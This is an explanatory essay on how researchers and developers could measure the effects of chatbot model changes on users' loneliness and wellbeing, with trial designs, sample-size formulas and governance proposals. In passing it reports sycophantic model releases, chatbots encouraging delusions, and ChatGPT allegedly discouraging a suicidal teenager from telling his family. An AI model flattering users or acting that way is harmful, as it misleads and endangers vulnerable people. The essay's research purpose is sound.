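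The link with heavy use doesn't fill that gap, because the researchers didn't randomise how long people used the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone. In each group of 100 people, 20 have a bad month, which raises their loneliness score by one point. Ten of these 20 become heavy users, compared with 8 of the other 80. So 10 of the 18 heavy users had a bad month (56%), but only 10 of the 82 lighter users did (12%), which makes the heavy users 0.43 points lonelier on average. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this difference if the bad month began after the first survey.

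To estimate the effect of time spent, researchers would have to randomise it, for instance by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty. If an engaging voice made people talk for longer, researchers could instead use the assigned voice as an instrumental variable for time spent, but only if it affected loneliness solely through time spent. The voice might also affect loneliness in other ways.

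### Compared with what, and for how long?

Some trials ask some participants to do another activity instead of talking to a chatbot. This helps separate the chatbot's effect from that of sitting down to type every day, but the measured effect then depends on which activity is used for comparison.

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li studied 296 first-semester university students, who each spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or writing in a journal. The chatbot seemed to reduce negative mood but not loneliness. UBC News reports that only the students who had texted another student were less lonely at the end.

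Those students got more than text messages, though. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* notes that the pairs first met in person, so each student had gained an acquaintance on a new campus. They were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study. I think this means a supportive chatbot is a poor substitute for a new acquaintance, but not that it's worse than nothing.

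With about 100 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference between the chatbot and the journal. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but the trial didn't randomise how much support people gave.

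Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran an easier test by assigning 183 people to use Replika or play word games, which take up time but offer no company. They still found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With roughly 90 people per group, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 SD before any adjustment, so they could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

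People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends, and people who wanted more connection tended to see it that way. But the researchers randomised the use of Replika, not how humanlike it seemed, so seeing it as humanlike may not have caused the greater effects. The same limit applies to heavy use in the trial by Fang and colleagues, which was not randomised either.

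The most positive results come from shorter experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a conversation with an AI companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did. In another study by the same team, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, but the relief from loneliness didn't build up over the week.

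This needn't contradict the French trial. Suppose a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.5 points for an hour after each conversation, but daily use slowly raises a person's usual loneliness from 5.0 to 5.2 over a month. Suppose also that their usual loneliness would stay at 5.0 if they changed nothing, rise to 5.2 if they wrote about their worries in a journal, and fall to 4.8 if they texted another person.

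| What the researchers compare | Apparent effect of the chatbot on loneliness |
|---|---|
| Just after a conversation and just before it | −0.5 |
| Chatbot and life as usual, after a month | +0.2 |
| Chatbot and journal, after a month | 0 |
| Chatbot and another person, after a month | +0.4 |

All four results are correct and describe the same chatbot. The numbers are invented, so they show only that the published findings could be consistent with each other.

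The choice of participants also matters, because severely lonely students have more room to improve than Li's students did. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo in which 120 severely lonely students followed a plan for using Replika and became less lonely. But they could probably tell which group was supposed to benefit, and PsyPost warns that this may have influenced their answers.

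### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Version experiments largely avoid that problem, because everyone talks to a chatbot and nobody needs to know that other people's behaves differently.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to producing a reply. The researchers found a direction in these numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, and added more or less of it:

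steered activation = usual activation + λ × relationship-seeking direction

The study used five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and sociable). At zero, the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. λ works rather like the dose in a drug trial, and participants can't easily override it through conversation, as they sometimes can override written instructions.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

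| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot (0 to 100) | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (95% CI −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

So a warmer chatbot made people more attached to it without making them detectably better or worse off. The intervals are narrow, so this is much stronger evidence of little difference in wellbeing than the nine-condition trial provides, at least over four weeks. Attachment was highest at a moderate dose (λ = 0.5) and lower at the maximum. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28, not far from that peak.

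The topic seemed to matter more for health than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 SD, 95% CI −0.11 to −0.01). This fits the French finding that daily personal conversations did harm, and since both groups chatted with an AI daily, the subject itself may be part of the reason. Or talking about politics may have helped people. To check this, Kirk and colleagues looked at 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed emotions for a month, which suggests that the people who discussed emotions missed a benefit more than they were directly harmed. But people weren't randomly assigned to the one-conversation study, so this comparison is weaker.

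The researchers also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it, which they treat as a sign of dependency. About 23% fitted this pattern. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because random ups and downs would make some people fit the pattern anyway. The difference between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version, about one more showed the pattern than among 23 people given a relationship-avoiding version.

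Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied a different trait, sycophancy. In their longest study, 1,364 American adults either had no assigned AI or discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o in 12 conversations over three weeks. The sycophantic version agreed with the user, the neutral one offered several perspectives and the challenging one argued back.

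Participants who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version (a difference of 0.20 SD). They also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their mood was no different. The researchers think that a chatbot that understands people effortlessly makes human conversation seem like harder work.

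Satisfaction was only an exploratory outcome, and three of the four main outcomes, including how well people felt others understood them, showed no significant difference. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because flattery could do the most damage there. The effect may therefore be smaller in ordinary use. The group without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it couldn't serve as a comparison for weekly satisfaction. The 0.19-point gap shows that the sycophantic version was worse than the neutral one, but not whether either was worse than no chatbot.

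### Random release and holdout groups

A developer can run the same kind of experiment on its own users whenever it replaces a model. Most large releases are gradual anyway, so the developer only has to choose at random which users get the new model first.

Suppose the developer gives every account a random number from 1 to 100. Accounts 1 to 10 get the new model in the first week, 11 to 20 in the second, and so on. In week five, half the users have the new model and half the old one, and both groups have experienced the same news, weather and school holidays. The developer surveys both groups on the same day and subtracts one average from the other. It doesn't have to project a trend, as it would with an interrupted time series, or assume that early and late adopters are alike.

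The group still on the old model shrinks as the rollout proceeds and disappears in week ten. To study slower effects, the developer can keep a *holdout group*, a random few per cent of users who stay on the old model for, say, six months. If the developer surveys far more people on the new model, precision depends almost entirely on how many holdout users answer. Detecting a difference of 0.03 SD would take about 9,000 answers from the holdout. If one user in ten answers surveys, the holdout needs about 90,000 accounts, a tiny share of a service with hundreds of millions of users.

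If OpenAI had let a random tenth of ChatGPT's users keep GPT-4o in August 2025, it could have estimated how GPT-5's arrival affected everyone else. The estimate would still have included the effect of the faults on launch day, but a later survey could have shown whether the overall effect lasted after those faults were fixed.

If a developer releases a new model to a random group of users first, others who hear about it may resent having to wait, or may try a competitor's model. If users can switch models themselves, the developer should estimate the intention-to-treat effect. It also has to keep surveying people who leave. A developer shouldn't delay a fix for dangerous behavior, such as encouraging delusions, just to preserve a comparison group.

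A developer can also keep a holdout group on the original model through several releases. If each of five releases raised loneliness by 0.01 SD, the developer would probably miss every individual change, but the total difference from the holdout group would be 0.05 SD. However, after a year the original model may be so far behind that many people in the holdout group stop using it.

### Why engagement and ratings are poor outcomes

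The developer already knows how long each user spends with the chatbot, whether they come back and how they rate its replies, and may be tempted to use these figures instead of a survey.

Experiments comparing versions of a model suggest that this would often favour the wrong one. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A one-day test would have overstated the lasting difference almost threefold, and the more engaging versions had no measurable health benefit. People's growing wish for AI companionship could also easily raise a developer's retention figures.

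Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three versions, unlabeled, and choose one to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The conversations were very short, so some people might have tired of the flattery later. A developer that relied on this test would have released the version that left people less satisfied with their social lives in the longer study.

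The French participants also rated their conversations as pleasant while becoming lonelier. People may reasonably want a pleasant conversation even if it does nothing for their loneliness. But a developer can't learn from its rating what the user would otherwise have done that evening.

Higher engagement sometimes accompanies better wellbeing. In Li's trial, the students who had texted another person were the least lonely afterwards and the most likely to carry on. But that result compares a chatbot with a person, and a developer's usage figures cover only the chatbot.

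## How should a developer study the next model change?

Suppose a developer has 20 million weekly users and plans to release a warmer model on 1 March. It is 1 December, and nobody has measured these users' wellbeing. The developer mostly can't find out how its chatbot has affected them so far, but three months is long enough to set up a good study of the new model.

### Choosing the question

The developer should first write down the estimand. Here it could be how much getting the warmer model on 1 March, instead of keeping the old one, changes loneliness twelve weeks later among adults who used the chatbot every week in November. This group includes people who stop using the chatbot after 1 March.

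The developer also has to decide what result would change its plans. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In an A/B test, which randomly gives different versions to real users, people preferred a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

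OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the launch was "the wrong call" and that the A/B tests didn't have the right signals. The tests probably showed correctly which version people liked, but they didn't measure how the versions affected them.

The plan needs a wellbeing outcome and a rule for how that outcome will affect the release decision. For example, the developer might release the warmer model to everyone only if the 95% interval rules out a rise in loneliness of more than 0.10 SD. This is safer than requiring "no significant harm", because a tiny study would nearly always pass that test.

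### How many people to recruit

To compare two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SD. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For 0.10 SD, n is about 1,570. If 20% of people drop out, the developer has to start with 1,570 / 0.8, or about 1,960 per group. Detecting 0.05 SD would take four times as many.

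A dropout rate of 20% may be optimistic. Zhao and colleagues lost that share of participants in a trial that lasted a few weeks and paid well. Anthropic lost 72% of its survey participants in six months, and at that rate the developer would need about 5,600 people per group.

Surveying the panel in December, January and February, before the release, makes the estimate much more precise. One earlier score that correlates with the final one at 0.73, as before, reduces the 1,570 to about 730. Averaging three earlier scores smooths out people's good and bad weeks, which reduces it further to about 550, assuming that any two surveys correlate equally.

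The developer should still recruit all 3,920 people. If 1,570 people in each group finish, the 95% interval will extend about 0.07 SD either side of the estimate without earlier scores, or 0.04 SD with three earlier scores. A model with no effect on loneliness would then pass the release rule 80% of the time without earlier scores and almost always with three.

If one invited user in twenty agrees to take part, the developer needs to send about 78,000 invitations. It should invite a random sample of active users on both phones and the website, and ask for an email address to reach people who later leave. Participants should agree to take the surveys, to have their answers linked with usage records, and to get the new model on a randomly chosen date. The last of the three surveys should come before any announcement of the new model, in case the news itself affects people.

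### Releasing the model at random

After the February survey, the developer randomly assigns half of the panel to the warmer model on 1 March and keeps the other half on the old one until June. Zhao and colleagues first sorted people into blocks with similar daily use and account age, then randomised within each block. The developer could also block people by their starting loneliness, so that very lonely people don't end up mostly in one group by chance. The developer then surveys both groups on the same days, two, six and twelve weeks after the release.

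New models usually differ from old ones in several ways. OpenAI's April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

If the March model is warmer and remembers more, the developer can randomise the two changes separately. A quarter of the panel gets both changes, a quarter gets neither, and the other two quarters get one change each. Comparing everyone who has the warmer tone with everyone who doesn't still uses the whole panel, so estimating the average effect of warmth requires no extra participants. Finding out whether warmth and memory are worse together is harder, because detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

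### New users and people who leave

From December, the developer should ask people at sign-up how lonely they are and whether they have ever used a chatbot. For those who haven't, the loneliness answer is a true pre-exposure baseline, which nobody can collect later. If 200,000 people sign up each month, 10% answer, and 5% of those are new to chatbots, the developer will collect 1,000 baselines a month.

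These people may have signed up during a bad spell, so the developer can't assume that the chatbot caused any later change in their scores. The developer could pay a random half of them to wait a month before starting, which would turn the survey into a small trial of starting to use a chatbot. A cheaper but weaker option is to compare them with similar people who have still never used one.

The developer must also keep surveying people who leave, since the people the warmer model upsets may quit first. It must pay both groups the same for each survey.

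### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before March, the developer should post its analysis plan on a public registry. The French trial of daily chatbot conversations is a good example. Fréget and colleagues ran a pilot with 1,000 people, then specified their main equation, subgroups and the cutoff score separating more lonely from less lonely participants. They promised to document any deviations and to publish their code and anonymised data.

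They also grouped their outcomes into three families and planned to adjust the p-values within each. Without this adjustment, a developer that tests five independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive if the new model changes nothing.

The product team should agree to the plan too. After a 2025 study by OpenAI and MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues objected that the study had too few participants and lacked rigour, and the idea lapsed for months. The objections had some merit, since the study hadn't randomised how long people used the chatbot. But a company should decide what evidence it would accept before it sees results that might slow its growth.

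### If the company refuses to randomise

The product team may insist on giving everyone the new model at once, perhaps because a competitor has just released one. The panel is still useful in that case, and the developer has several fallbacks.

Engineers often release models in stages anyway. If they decide which users get the new model first by the last digit of sequentially assigned account numbers, the order is as good as random for studying the change's effects.

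If the new model is optional at first, the developer can invite a random half of the panel to switch. Suppose 50% of invited people switch, compared with 20% of the others. Dividing the difference in loneliness between the two groups by 0.30, the difference in their switching rates, gives the effect on people who switched because of the invitation. But detecting an effect of 0.10 SD on them requires 1 / 0.30², or about 11 times as many people as if everyone invited switched and no one else did. That is 17,400 per group before any adjustment.

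If neither option is possible, the developer can recruit users of a rival chatbot in December, survey them on the same days as its own users, and compare how the two groups change (difference-in-differences). If it can't do that either, it has to rely on an interrupted time series. Three surveys are too few to show a trend, so it should start asking short weekly questions now, which would give it about a dozen measurements before the release.

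| Design | Question it answers | Data it needs | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random release dates | How does the new model compare with the old one? | Surveys of both groups on the same days | Dropout doesn't make the groups differ |
| Long-term holdout group | What do several releases add up to? | A random few per cent of users on the old model | Holdout users don't leave or switch |
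| Deactivation experiment | What happens when existing users stop? | Volunteers, and a check on whether they stopped | Volunteers resemble other users |
| Randomly added use | What happens when people use it more? | Records of how much they used it | Use on request resembles chosen use |
| Random invitation | How does the new model affect people who switch because of the invitation? | Take-up in both groups | The invitation has no other effect on wellbeing |
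| Regression discontinuity | How does access affect people near a cutoff? | Exact scores, dates or ages | Nothing else changes at the cutoff |
| Difference-in-differences | Did users change more than a comparison group? | Scores for both groups before and after | Both would have changed equally |
| Interrupted time series | Did wellbeing shift when the model arrived? | Many measurements before the release | The earlier trend would have continued |
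| Synthetic control | How did a chatbot affect a whole country? | Long records from many places | The stand-in would have kept matching |
| Survey at sign-up | How do new users fare against similar non-users? | Scores from before first use | The survey captures why people start |
| Adjusted survey of current users | Are users worse off than similar non-users? | One survey that includes non-users | There are no hidden confounders |
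| Labelled chat logs | How common is a type of conversation? | Logs and a hand-labelled random sample | The human labels are right |

### Harms too rare for the panel

The main outcome is average loneliness, but the developer's worst fear is probably that the warmer model will contribute to a suicide or a psychotic episode. For an event that happens to a share p₁ of people under the old model and p₂ under the new one, the number needed in each group is

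n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Detecting a rise to 0.18% would take about 287,000 people per group, far more than any survey panel has. But OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so that rise would mean more than 300,000 additional people having such conversations each week.

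The imaginary developer could randomise release dates for millions of users outside the panel and compare their chat logs. But if its classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, as in the earlier example, false alarms raise the number needed to about 1.4 million users per group. This assumes the classifier has the same error rates for both models, which is doubtful when one is warmer, so the developer would have to check by hand-labelling chats from each.

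For any rare event, detecting a 20% increase takes roughly 430 / p₁ people per group, where p₁ is the event's rate in the comparison group. If the event happens to 1 user in 10,000 during the study, that is 4.3 million people per group. Chat logs also don't record deaths or hospital admissions.

A panel with no psychotic episodes would not be very reassuring either. When a study of n people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 1,570 people on the warmer model, the upper limit is 0.19%, or 38,000 of the developer's 20 million users.

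Clinicians therefore need to review individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway, but a developer can see what its chatbot did and decide to stop that behavior without knowing how often it occurs. In one case, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line to a suicidal teenager, Adam Raine, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. (OpenAI denies the allegations in his parents' lawsuit.)

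A transcript may not be enough to judge a case, since people in very different states can write similar things. Morrin et al. (2026) want patients to be able to donate transcripts, with consent, to a clinical monitoring system that links each transcript to health outcomes.

Companies could also pool their results. Six developers with 50,000 people in each group would together have 300,000 per group. They would have to agree on what counts as a case. Because a companion app and a work assistant have different users, each developer would also have to compare its new model with its own old one before the companies combined the differences.

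### When the average is zero

Suppose the warmer model makes 2% of users lonelier by 1 SD and everyone else less lonely by 0.02 SD. The average effect is almost zero, so the model passes the release rule even though it makes 400,000 of the developer's 20 million users much lonelier.

The analysis plan should therefore name the people most likely to be harmed. The MIT Media Lab reports that in the OpenAI trial, negative effects were more likely among people with a stronger tendency towards attachment and those who saw the AI as a friend. These are only correlations, but a reasonable basis for choosing subgroups. To detect an effect of 0.10 SD among people who make up a tenth of users, the developer needs 1,570 of them in each group. An ordinary sample would need 15,700 people per group to include that many, so it is better to invite more of these people and give each of them less weight in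 the overall average.

The developer should also compare the share of people in each group who got much worse. If 5% of people on the old model and 7% on the new one become at least two points lonelier, about 2,200 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. This comparison can reveal harm even when nobody has guessed which users are vulnerable.

### Protecting the participants

A study that tests whether a product makes people lonelier, and asks them about depression, should have explicit consent and an outside ethics review, even though companies routinely run A/B tests without asking each user. Zhao and colleagues had approval from Stanford's review board, and the MIT part of OpenAI's 2025 research also had ethics approval.

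The developer should test the warmer model's replies before any user gets it. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends long conversations in which the risk escalates, scoring designed with clinicians' help, and checks for needless refusals as well as harmful replies. These tests can identify a model that should never enter a trial, though they can't show how people will feel after three months.

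Making the control group wait can be wrong if the new model is safer. GPT-5, for example, was less validating than GPT-4o, but psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. If the March model is also better at recognising a crisis, the developer should add that improvement to the old model and randomise only the warmth. If the developer can't separate the two changes, it shouldn't withhold the safer model for the study.

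The study also needs rules for stopping early. If an outside committee checks the results five times and stops whenever p is below 0.05, a harmless model has about a 14% chance of failing, so the early checks should use a much stricter threshold. Clinicians should review each serious case promptly, without waiting for the statistics, and have the power to pause the release if the model encouraged a delusion or a plan for self-harm.

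OpenAI monitored its April update for two days, then took about 24 hours to roll it back. It has since committed to blocking launches over worrying behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". But the version it restored was also too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. A developer should test the old model as carefully as the new one, since it may need a safe version to restore.

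Some participants will be in distress whichever model they have. The last question of the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm, and a developer shouldn't include it unless someone qualified will read the answers quickly and respond. Otherwise the eight-question version is the better choice, along with details of local crisis services for every participant.

### Who should run the study?

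The developer has a stake in the result. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A finding that a warmer model made people lonelier would be bad news for a company with that goal.

Outsiders can't easily check what companies publish. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the AI researcher Anka Reuel says there is "no independent source to corroborate it". The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues that people also can't compare companies or repeat their studies when data and methods are unpublished. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for the state's legislature, recommends requiring transparency by law, partly to build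 up the evidence.

Funding outside researchers helps, but the terms matter. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) examines OpenAI's $5 million programme for research on teenagers and AI. OpenAI scores proposals partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, even ones unfavourable to AI companies. But its own researchers sit on the panel that chooses the projects, and it doesn't require researchers to register their studies or publish the results, though it strongly encourages them to publish.

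Companies have real reasons to limit access, although these can also be convenient. Tech Policy Press notes that sharing data posed a difficult privacy problem for social media companies, but that they also had little incentive to help researchers who might criticise their products. Anthropic ran a pilot that let outsiders study its logs, and reports in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that privacy and legal review made the work slow and expensive. It also withheld descriptions of how people got around its safeguards.

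Anthropic's contracts let the researchers publish inconvenient findings. The company could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. However, Anthropic staff made the final decision about which data to share, so the researchers still depended on the company they were studying. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

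That test isn't enough for a wellbeing panel, which has to follow the same people over time. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its analysis of the privacy risks if it supported that kind of research. A combination of dates, moods and life events can identify someone even without a name. Researchers could work with the linked records on a secure server and take away only totals for large groups.

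For the March release, a university could recruit the panel, make the random assignments and keep the survey answers, while the developer supplies the models and the usage records. They should sign the contract before the first survey, and it should let the university publish the result even if the developer has already released the warmer model to everyone.
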